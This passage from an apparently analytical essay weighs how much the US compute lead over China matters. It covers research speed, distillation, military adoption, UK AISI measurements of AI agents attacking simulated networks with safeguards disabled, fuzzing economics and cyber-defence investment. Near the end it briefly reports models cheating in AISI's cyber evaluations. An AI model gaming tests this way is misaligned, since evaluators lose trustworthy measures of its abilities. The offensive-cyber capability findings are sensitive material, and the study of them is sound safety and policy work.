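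The gap in new production is even wider. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's production of computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Chinese labs make up part of the difference with American chips that they smuggle in or rent abroad.

To measure the lead in months, analysts usually take a Chinese model's test scores and find when an American model first matched them. Using an index that combines many tests, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the best proprietary ones. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, so compute alone doesn't determine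 how good a company's published model will be, although Amazon may not have been trying to build the most capable model it could.

The measured gap depends a good deal on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which are harder for developers to prepare for. Release dates can also mislead. American labs often hold back their best models for a while, so ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

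How much capability a month of lead represents also depends on how fast models are improving. Mozilla estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of the tasks they can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Closed models were doubling that length every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models could. With a doubling time of 11 months, the same lag would mean tasks only 1.3 times as long. Zvi made this point in *On Kimi K3* about an earlier Moonshot model, which trailed by fewer months than its predecessors, "but the months are denser now".

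### From compute to research speed

Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold edge in compute makes a lab's research something like 1.9 times as fast, if both labs have equally capable models. The extra chips run more experiments at once and more AI researchers, but some experiments can't start until others have finished. If speed is a power of compute, v = C^α, then

α = ln 1.9 / ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

Doubling compute multiplies speed by 2^0.51, which adds about 43%. The table sets the Chinese lab's compute and speed at 1.

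| Compute | Research speed | Speed gained per added unit of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2.03 | 0.30 |
| 8 | 2.90 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 4.14 | 0.15 |

Returns to compute diminish more slowly than returns to nuclear warheads did. The research speed gained per unit of compute falls by a little under 30% with each doubling, whereas the deaths per added warhead in McNamara's table roughly halved. The formula also sets no upper limit on research speed.

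Under the formula, the United States widens its lead more by keeping a chip from China than by adding one of its own. The ratio of the two labs' speeds depends only on the ratio of their compute. When the American lab has 3.5 times as much compute, denying the Chinese lab a small amount therefore widens the lead as much as giving the American lab 3.5 times that amount.

Parrack's 1.9 is a rough estimate, so the exponent derived from it is uncertain too. With an exponent of 0.3 the American lab would be about 1.5 times as fast, and with 0.7 about 2.4 times. The result depends just as much on which labs are compared. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A tenfold advantage would make research about 3.3 times as fast. Epoch doubts that scarcity makes labs inventive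 enough to compensate for having less compute, because testing new algorithms takes a lot of it and the richer labs probably have the best researchers.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute. If the leading Chinese lab has less than 29% of the country's total, pooling would give China more compute than an American lab that has 3.5 times as much as the leading Chinese one. The American advantage in speed would then disappear unless American companies, which compete with each other, pooled their compute too. If both countries pooled all their compute, the 9-to-1 American lead would make American research about 3.1 times as fast as Chinese research.

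### From research speed to a lead

A lab that works 1.9 times as fast as its rival should pull further ahead every year. The rival needs 12 months to make the progress the leader makes in 6.3, so the lead should grow by 5.7 months a year, or about 17 months in three years. But Epoch's estimate of the American lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never passed 14. The American advantage in speed may have been smaller when AI did less of the research. Still, much of the shortfall is probably due to American advances leaking to China.

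Suppose that by copying, the Chinese lab closes a fixed share, c, of the gap each month. The gap stops growing when

1 − 1/v = c · L

The left-hand side is the time the Chinese lab loses each month by being slower, and the right-hand side is the time it regains by copying. With v at 1.9 and a steady lead of seven months, c is about 0.07. The table shows how the lead would eventually change from this baseline.

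| Change | Frontier lead |
|---|---|
| None | 7 months |
| American lab doubles its compute | 9.3 months |
| American lab has unlimited compute | 14.8 months |
| Copying falls by half | 14 months |

In this model, halving the leakage adds three times as much to the lead as doubling compute. Even with unlimited compute, the lead can't exceed 15 months, because a larger lead leaves China more to copy.

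IFP reached a similar result in a different way. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, it calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another model's output, cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months before distillation and half that after it. The next doubling would require as much new compute as the American labs already have and would add less than two months.

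### How the lead leaks

Even without copying, a rival eventually reaches today's frontier because training gets cheaper. An image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 cost $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). The paper distinguishes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance because it requires less investment. The performance effect is that a given investment buys better performance, so the biggest investors can develop new capabilities.

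As training gets cheaper, rivals can acquire capabilities the leader already has, but this does not remove the leader's advantage in new ones. CNAS, an American think tank, projected that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. At that rate, a rival with a ninth of the leader's budget could afford to train today's leading model after about 19 months, without increasing its budget.

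Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, shortens the time Chinese labs need to catch up with American ones. American labs now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model improves by trial and error, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A lab that distills the resulting model can skip much of this work. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

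Anthropic's reports suggest that copying of its models grew quickly in 2026. Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that the three Chinese companies Anthropic had accused of copying accounted for over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September, Anthropic reported that five companies had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that researchers affiliated with China's armed forces and defence industry had done much of the published work on how to avoid detection.

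It is less certain how much all this helps. Epoch AI compared DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models trained on its output. One with 32 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, against R1's 97.3%. But a model with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9% on a harder test, against R1's 79.8%. Epoch tentatively guesses that distillation can shrink a tenfold gap in compute severalfold but not close it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the campaigns Anthropic first reported had a very mixed effect, partly because labs use most distilled material for routine work such as cleaning up existing data. In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House complained of "industrial-scale" distillation but conceded that the copies don't match the originals' full performance, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed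 Wires* (2026).

Copying also works less well the closer the follower gets. Zhang Yiming, the founder of TikTok's owner ByteDance, has banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* gives one reported reason: distillation might let ByteDance keep closing the gap with Anthropic's Claude but would make Claude hard to surpass. In the equation above, the gain from copying falls to zero as L falls to zero.

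American labs have now made distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic says early evidence shows a 90–99% fall in the data harvested, although it expects attackers to find ways around the new measures and might lose 5–7% of its revenue. ChinaTalk points out that when a model works on software, customers still see its code and many of its actions, and can train on them.

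The US government tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months. In the steady-state equation, a nine-month gap corresponds to a fall of only about a fifth in c, so a great deal of copying would continue. Chinese releases in 2027 will be a good test of how much the earlier gap depended on copying.

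Theft could erase a lead much faster. Parrack calls the American lead effectively an illusion if China can copy the weights (the trained model's parameters) overnight. He notes that the leading labs aren't on track to protect them from theft by a state.

### Nine times as many AI workers

Even if the two countries' models are equally good, the United States can run more copies of them. Each AI worker needs chip time, so a country with nine times the compute can run roughly nine times as many workers. Running models therefore doesn't have the diminishing returns that research has, at least when measured by the number of workers.

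The American advantage in compute for running models could be higher than nine to one. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China puts half of its unit into research. If the United States puts the same amount into research, it has 8.5 units left for running models and China has 0.5, which gives the 17-to-1 advantage that Parrack describes. If three American labs each matched the Chinese research effort separately, the ratio would be 15 to 1.

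Heim's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* (2025) made the related argument that a country with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but can't make many of them. Heim also forecast that Chinese models would probably catch up with American ones in 2025. That was wrong by Epoch's index, on which American labs have built every frontier model since 2023, but the argument about quantity still holds.

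The security these workers provide may not grow ninefold. In the ratio form of the contest success function, doubling American compute from nine to 18 times China's raises the chance of success only from 90% to about 95%.

Parrack suggests that the United States could assign several AI defenders to every Chinese AI attacker. But an attacker can choose where to concentrate. If 900 defenders are spread evenly across 100 computer systems, each system has nine. A rival could send 100 attackers against one system and outnumber its defenders by about 11 to 1. Software can move much faster than soldiers, so the defenders might recover their advantage, but only if they notice the attack in time.

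Other work is limited by things that more chips can't provide. Nine times as many AI engineers may design a better drone, but building it still requires a factory and a supply of parts. AI workers add the most security where the work is software and there is still plenty left to do.

### Years to use what models gain in months

The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, describes a lead of three to six months as effectively meaningless in military terms, because armed forces take years to absorb AI. They have to turn a model into something that units can use.

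Slow deployment doesn't erase a lead in AI models if both countries are equally slow. If each takes three years to put a model into service, the country with a seven-month lead will still field models that are seven months ahead. It loses that advantage only if its rival puts models into service at least seven months faster.

Replacing models slowly does more damage. Suppose both armed forces install their country's latest model every 24 months, at unrelated times, and the United States has a seven-month lead. China will have the better model in use about a quarter of the time, when its last update came more than seven months after the American one. If both update every 12 months, that share falls to 9%. Extending the American lead to 14 months with a 24-month cycle has the same effect. Halving the time between updates therefore helps as much here as doubling the lead, and probably costs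 far less than the compute needed to double it.

Updating quickly is hard for reasons that have little to do with chips. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that the Pentagon's biggest obstacle is the gap between a prototype and a system that units trust enough to use. Closing that gap takes clean data, secure networks, clear legal authority and connections to old equipment. Most military AI also depends on an internet link that an enemy would try to cut. The US Army's project to build systems that work without one is at an early stage.

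Anthropic expects a state to field a new capability "in weeks, not years". This is most plausible for cyber operations, where a government can use a model in a data centre almost as soon as the model exists. Anthropic also applies this timeline to autonomous targeting and drone swarms, where it is plausible for an army that already has suitable drones and tested ways of updating them, but much less plausible for one that doesn't.

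Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, accepts that access to the best models is necessary but not sufficient for a military advantage. He proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff in AI companies and get exclusive use of important new capabilities for a while before public release. Delaying the release would give Chinese labs less time to copy a model before American forces had it working.

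### What a lead is worth

Anthropic makes the most detailed case that the lead is vital. It argues that if a Chinese lab had been the first to build a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks, Beijing could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Anthropic also argues that a close race pressures labs to skip safety tests, and that the United States can bargain better with China if it is well ahead. It thinks stricter controls on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

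American officials have made the same case more bluntly. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

Anthropic competes with the labs it wants to restrict, but its example explains how a short lead could matter. A lead gives a country a period of exclusive use, when it can do something that lasts, such as repair its software before a rival can attack it. But if the repairs take five months, a seven-month lead is long enough, and another seven months would add little for that purpose.

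Few people who argue for a longer American compute lead say how large a lead would be enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the US needed to be, and reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody seemed to have a clear answer. The policies they favoured suggested that they thought a larger lead was always better. The Air Force's requests for Minuteman missiles raised the same problem in the 1960s, but McNamara had a damage table to judge them against.

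Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, doubts that anyone has shown how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop developing AI while China continues, but he asks whether an advantage works outside tests, survives the other side's countermeasures, can spread through a large force and lasts beyond the next release. Military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies, and China may be ahead in some of these regardless of how its models score.

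Bauschard is right about the state of the evidence. Anthropic's paper relies on scenarios and on what Mythos Preview can do, and doesn't describe a conflict that a few months' lead decided. Few wars have involved such models, so the lack of an example doesn't show that the lead is worthless.

Pilz and colleagues distinguish two kinds of task, which helps show where each side is likely to be right. On some tasks, performance has a ceiling. Software has recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. Sorting military supply requests may be similar, in which case a rival seven months behind would soon do it just as well. On other tasks, models compete directly, and a small advantage may bring a disproportionate reward. Cyber operations and electronic warfare probably belong in this group. Even a large lead in general test scores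 is therefore a poor guide to security unless it is clear which kind of task the lead would affect.

### If AI speeds up its own development

Bauschard's objection weakens if AI takes over AI research, because a small lead might then grow into a large one. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI systems doing research, which may find further improvements. Anthropic expects a lead in compute to compound into a lead in algorithms this way.

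Whether progress would accelerate depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of algorithms speeds up research by 43%, as doubling compute does, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. Progress then accelerates if each doubling needs less than 43% more research than the one before, and slows if it needs more. For example, if each needs 20% more, the next three take about 10, 8.5 and 7 months, but if each needs twice as much, the next two take about 17 and 24 months.

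Faster progress would make a lead of the same length more valuable. Two countries seven months apart on the same path differ in efficiency by a factor of 1.5 if efficiency doubles every 12 months, but by a factor of four if it doubles every 3.5 months. The leader could also keep its best models for its own research, leaving rivals with less to distil.

AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecasts a crucial period of such acceleration in 2027–2028, when China will still be struggling to make its own advanced chips. If so, compute bought before then could be worth far more than compute bought later. IFP notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have said in an open letter that their companies are close to fully automating AI research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automation but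 are less sure how much faster capabilities would then improve.

Compute may limit how much AI can speed up its own development. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments and not on the supply of researchers, human or AI. Under that assumption, software progress can't keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, because even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Compute would remain valuable, but its returns would not grow explosively. In April 2026, Epoch AI described the gains from using AI in research as perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and expected that to change within a few years.

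The prospect of increasing returns may also make a lead more dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 warning from FP Analytics that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if its leaders believed the United States was about to gain a lasting advantage. Beijing has a deadline to act if both governments expect the lead to grow rather than stay at seven months.

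## Finding software flaws: measured returns to compute

Cybersecurity is one of the few fields in which researchers have measured how extra compute affects AI performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gives models security tasks and varies the number of tokens they may use. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes, and the compute a given model uses grows roughly in line with their number. With more tokens, a model can try more approaches, check its work and recover from mistakes.

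### Two simulated networks

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. The Last Ones imitates a company's network, and a complete attack on it takes 32 steps. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, and a complete attack takes seven.

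Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill for this. Results rose linearly with the logarithm of the budget, and AISI saw no sign of a plateau.

Newer models also did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run completed 22. On the industrial range, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

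Better models soon overtook these results. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's new model had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, a task that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. A newer version of Mythos Preview then completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

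AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

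### What log-linear returns mean

A result is log-linear when each tenfold increase in the budget adds the same amount. Opus 4.6 averaged about 10 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, so each tenfold increase adds about six. If T is the budget in millions of tokens, then

steps = 16 + 6 · log₁₀(T / 100)

The gain from one more million tokens is the slope of this curve, 6 / (T · ln 10), or about 2.6 / T, so it is inversely proportional to the number of tokens already spent. The gain is 0.26 steps at a budget of 10 million tokens and 0.026 at 100 million.

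The table prices tokens at $85 per 100 million, the cost of an Opus 4.6 run in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last two rows extrapolate the line beyond the budgets AISI tested.

| Budget (tokens) | Average steps | Extra tokens for one more step | Cost of that step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 10 | 4.7 million | $4 |
| 100 million | 16 | 47 million | $40 |
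| 1 billion | 22 | 470 million | $400 |
| 10 billion | 28 | 4.7 billion | $4,000 |

The curve therefore keeps rising, but with diminishing returns. Each further step takes about 47% more tokens than the one before, and the return per added token halves whenever the budget doubles. Deaths per added warhead fell at roughly the same rate in McNamara's table.

A planner can use such a curve to work out when to stop. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gave the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 18 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If solving a task is worth V and the planner has to commit the whole budget in advance, the best amount to spend is 0.18 · V / ln 10, or about 8% of V, which is $39 for a task worth $500. This amount doesn't depend on the price of tokens, so if tokens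 get cheaper, the planner should spend the same amount and run the model for longer.

The curve flattens in some cases. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) counted a model as having levelled off if, at the largest budget, a further tenfold increase would add less than one percentage point to its score. On AISI's narrower cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so probably because the remaining steps were too hard, and the newer version of Mythos Preview did so at a high score that left little room to improve.

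Some kinds of work also gain little from extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues found almost no gain beyond 16,000 tokens on a set of medical questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets improved results on a test of attacking skills but made no meaningful difference on a defensive one. AISI suspects that compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program to see whether an attack succeeded.

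### Minimum budgets and costs

Some tasks need a minimum number of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its narrower tasks were solvable only with more than 10 million tokens, and that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million. Ten runs of 10 million tokens use the same total as one run of 100 million, but on AISI's evidence none of the ten would complete The Last Ones. A state's results can therefore depend as much on how it divides its compute as on how much it has.

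AISI found that the longer a task would take a skilled person, the more tokens it needs. The successful run with the fewest tokens used roughly in proportion to h^0.7 to h^1.0, where h is the time the person would take. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions and a week-long task took billions. This helps explain the log-linear curve, because each larger token budget makes it possible to complete another group of longer tasks.

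Returns look better if we measure the length of tasks a model can complete instead of the share it solves. At the 2026 frontier, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the length of task that a model could complete 80% of the time from about two hours to about 14. That is seven times the length for 20 times the tokens, so returns diminish much more slowly than in the table above. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. Still, if the flaws that matter most to a country take the longest to find, task length is probably the better measure.

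The runs cost little. AISI's runs on the narrower tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, cost about $10 on average and at most $60. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50.

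Low prices don't help much if extra tokens don't improve the model's results. A run of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a seventieth of the $85 it cost with Opus 4.6. If DeepSeek's results had risen as steeply with tokens as those of Opus 4.6, spending $85 on it would have added about 11 steps. But DeepSeek did worse on the range than Sonnet 4.5, which had already stopped gaining from extra tokens.

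AISI and Irregular, a security company that ran similar tests, also looked at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It falls at first as the budget for each run grows, because very short runs rarely succeed. Later it rises, because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. An agency with many systems to check should usually stop each run near the point where the cost per success is lowest and move on to the next system. The diminishing returns in the table apply to searching one system more deeply, so the agency can keep gaining by searching more systems until it runs out of worthwhile ones.

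### The exponential cost of new flaws

Researchers had found a similar curve before AI models could do this work. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied a technique that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs until one makes it crash. They ran two popular fuzzing tools on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time in total. To estimate the effect of extra machines, they used the time of each discovery to calculate how much sooner a faster run would have made it.

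Böhme and Falk found that using more machines finds the same flaws proportionally faster. For example, 512 machines would need less than a minute to find what one machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. But finding additional flaws in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines for each new one. In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding flaws with 25,000 machines and finds five more by using 2.5 million for a month. Once Google has fixed those five, an attacker with the same tools would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month.

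The explanation is that some flaws are far rarer than others. If p_i is the chance that a random input triggers flaw i, the expected number of flaws found after n inputs is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

A flaw that each input has probability p_i of triggering tends to turn up after about 1/p_i inputs. Suppose a program has five flaws, the most common triggered by one input in 1,000 and each of the others ten times rarer than the one before. On average, a fuzzer finds 1.7 of them after 10,000 inputs, 2.7 after 100,000 and 3.7 after a million, so each tenfold increase in inputs finds one more. If every flaw instead had a one-in-10,000 chance per input of being triggered, the fuzzer would find about three after 10,000 inputs and nearly all five after 100,000.

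By contrast, an attacker looking for one particular flaw gets nearly proportional returns at first. Testing twice as many inputs almost doubles the chance of finding it. The compute needed grows exponentially only when the search has exhausted the common flaws and moves on to rarer ones.

Böhme and Falk assume that every machine learns of every discovery at once, so their figures are optimistic. When they ran 32 fuzzers in parallel without sharing discoveries between them, coverage of the program grew much more slowly. The same may be true of AI agents. If so, a country with nine times as many AI workers would lose much of the benefit by having them all search the same software separately.

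### Whether AI moves the curve

For any one model, AISI's results follow much the same pattern as Böhme and Falk's. Each multiplication of the budget lets the model complete a few more long tasks, which correspond to the rare flaws in Böhme and Falk's results.

A new model can complete more steps with the same number of tokens. If Opus 4.6 kept to the trend in the table, it would need a billion tokens to average the 22 steps that Mythos Preview averaged with 100 million two months later. Averaging all 32 steps would take Opus about 46 billion tokens and almost $40,000. If the United States used all of its ninefold advantage in compute to run Opus for longer, it would gain a little under six steps, about as many as those two months of progress added. Mythos Preview's tokens may cost more, but the comparison suggests that a state can gain more from a better model than from running its current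 one for much longer.

Security researchers raised a similar point in response to Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results. One replied that better ways of choosing inputs can cut the compute needed to find a flaw by orders of magnitude, so the difficulty of finding it isn't fixed. AI models could change that difficulty even more, because they can read the code. A flaw that only one random input in a trillion would trigger may be fairly easy to find for a model that can work out what the program is supposed to do. On the Zero Energy range, the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges.

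New models also tend to make better use of extra compute. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved harder cyber tasks, solved them more reliably and used fewer tokens on tasks within their reach. AISI had estimated, using a limit of 2.5 million tokens, that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months. With a limit of 50 million, the trend for models of the past year is about 60% steeper. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks.

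AI therefore probably finds more flaws for a given amount of compute, but with returns that still diminish. A new model should find many flaws cheaply at first, including some that fuzzers would almost never reach. Once people have fixed those, the remaining flaws will be ones the model rarely finds, so returns should diminish until a better model arrives. AISI's tests can't confirm this because they measure progress through a network or the share of set tasks solved. For a closer equivalent of Böhme and Falk's study, researchers would run one model repeatedly on the same real program, fix everything it found each time, and count the new flaws per dollar.

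### From a test score to security

The Last Ones and Cooling Tower had no defenders, and models paid no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond, and AISI had to turn off some of Windows' security features. A mistake in its setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had disabled the safeguards that normally restrict what the models will do.

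Other features could make the results too low. AISI used fairly simple software to run the models, and thinks better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve their performance. A real network may also be easier to enter than Zero Energy, because it has users who make mistakes and old equipment that nobody has updated. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks on their own. He added that the test didn't show they could evade a capable security team.

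The scores call for some caution because, on the tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, AISI told models whether they had succeeded, so the models knew when to keep trying. In July 2026 AISI also reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so some successes may not show the skill that the task was meant to test.

Even a perfect score would measure only what a model can find or break into. A country becomes safer if somebody fixes a flaw that an enemy would otherwise have used. AISI came closer to measuring this in a two-week exercise on a test copy of its own research platform, where models looked for security mistakes and staff fixed several real ones. If staff can fix only ten flaws a week, using more compute to find 40 instead of 20 adds little security, except that staff can better choose which ten to fix. Whether attackers or defenders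 gain more from the same compute depends partly on how fast defenders fix the flaws.

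## Cyber defence: how much investment is enough

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) gives a well-known answer to how much a firm should spend on cyber defence if the attacker's behaviour never changes. It considers a firm protecting information such as a customer list. The firm's expected loss is the probability of an attack, multiplied by the probability that the attack succeeds and by the cost of a breach. Spending makes an attack less likely to succeed, but each further dollar achieves less. For the two broad families of curves that Gordon and Loeb used to relate spending to an attack's chance of success, the firm should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss, and should usually spend much less.

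### The 37% rule

The figure is 1/e, and a simple case shows where it comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same proportion of the remaining risk, so that spending z reduces an expected loss E to E·e^(−kz). The firm's total cost, E·e^(−kz) + z, is lowest when

z = ln(kE) / k

As a share of the expected loss this is ln(kE)/(kE), which peaks at 1/e when kE is about 2.7.

If a firm has an expected loss of $1 million and every $100,000 it spends on defence removes 63% of the remaining risk, it should spend $230,000, which reduces its risk to a tenth. If removing 63% of the remaining risk costs $368,000, the firm should spend $368,000. If it costs $1 million or more, the firm should spend nothing. Spending under this rule is therefore highest when defence works moderately well.

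Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm can make itself harder to breach but can't affect how likely an attack is. In the net-return formula, this means setting the rival's response, dy/dx, to zero. They also excluded national assets and catastrophic losses, so their rule was never meant for deciding how much a government should spend.

### The price of deterrence

In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, Ebel and Mitra (2022) added an attacker who responds. They adapted a RAND model of weapons deployment from around 1951. The attacker knows the chance, s, that one attempt will succeed and chooses the number of attempts, y. The chance of a breach is then 1 − (1 − s)^y. In the table, a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and each attempt costs $10,000.

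| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Attacker's best number of attempts | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.9 | 93% |
| 24% | 3.7 | 64% |
| 15% | 3.0 | 38% |
| 9.5% or less | 0 | 0% |

Better defence attracts more attempts at first, because an attacker who will probably succeed on the first try gains little from a fourth. Beyond a certain point, the number of attempts falls, and at 9.5% even one attempt isn't worth its cost. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of reaching that point the price of deterrence. So dy/dx is positive at first, as in an arms race, and later turns negative, which adds to the defender's return.

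Under these conditions, the best amount to spend can jump. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, a defender should pay the full price of deterrence if an attempted attack's initial chance of success is below about 80%, and nothing if it is higher. They also found that the best amount can approach the entire potential loss.

When attacks become cheaper, defenders have to spend more to deter them. If AI cuts the cost of an attempt from $10,000 to $1,000, the defender has to reduce the chance of success from 9.5% to 1% to deter the same attacker. A hostile government may be impossible to deter this way. If it valued access to a power grid at $100 million, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success to below 0.001% to deter $1,000 attempts.

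### Ten flaws and two searchers

If both sides use AI to search the same software, the attacker gains only from flaws that the defender hasn't found. These are called zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, assumed that a system has N flaws, that one unit of effort finds one of them, and that each side's discoveries are random and independent of the other's. With attacker effort A and defender effort D, neither above N, the expected number of zero-days is

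A · (N − D) / N

The table shows what happens with ten flaws when both sides make the same effort.

| Effort on each side | Zero-days | Added by attacker's next unit | Removed by defender's next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In offensive-then-defensive scaling, growth in effort on both sides first helps the attacker and later helps the defender. At low levels of effort, the two sides mostly find different flaws, so growth on both sides gives the attacker more zero-days, which are flaws the defender hasn't found. Once each side has found half the flaws, further growth favours the defender, who already knows about most of the flaws the attacker finds. Two countries that both add AI could therefore become less secure before they become safer, even if neither gets ahead.

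If one zero-day is enough to break in, the improvement may come very late. When each side has found eight of the ten flaws, the attacker still has a 98% chance of holding at least one zero-day, the same as when each had found two. At nine flaws each, the chance is 90%. But some attacks need several zero-days at once. Stuxnet used four, and an attack that needs four becomes impossible once the defender has found seven of the ten flaws.

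Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed constant returns to effort. They found that diminishing returns don't remove the pattern, but AISI measured log-linear returns to compute, which suggests that finding the last few flaws could take far more compute than finding all the others. The defender may therefore reach the favourable half of the curve only at great expense.

The model also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, which probably makes it too pessimistic. If both search with similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws. VulnCheck, a security company, reviewed a list of flaws that Anthropic had found and noticed that fixes for several had appeared before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, a group called AISLE found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic reported it.

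Overlaps like these can also help a defender estimate how many flaws remain. In the model, two independent searches that find A and D of the software's N flaws should have A·D/N in common. If one team finds 100 flaws, another finds 50, and ten are on both lists, the software probably has about 500 in total. If the teams used similar tools, they would tend to find the same flaws, making the overlap larger and the estimate too low.

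### Why drones may differ from missiles

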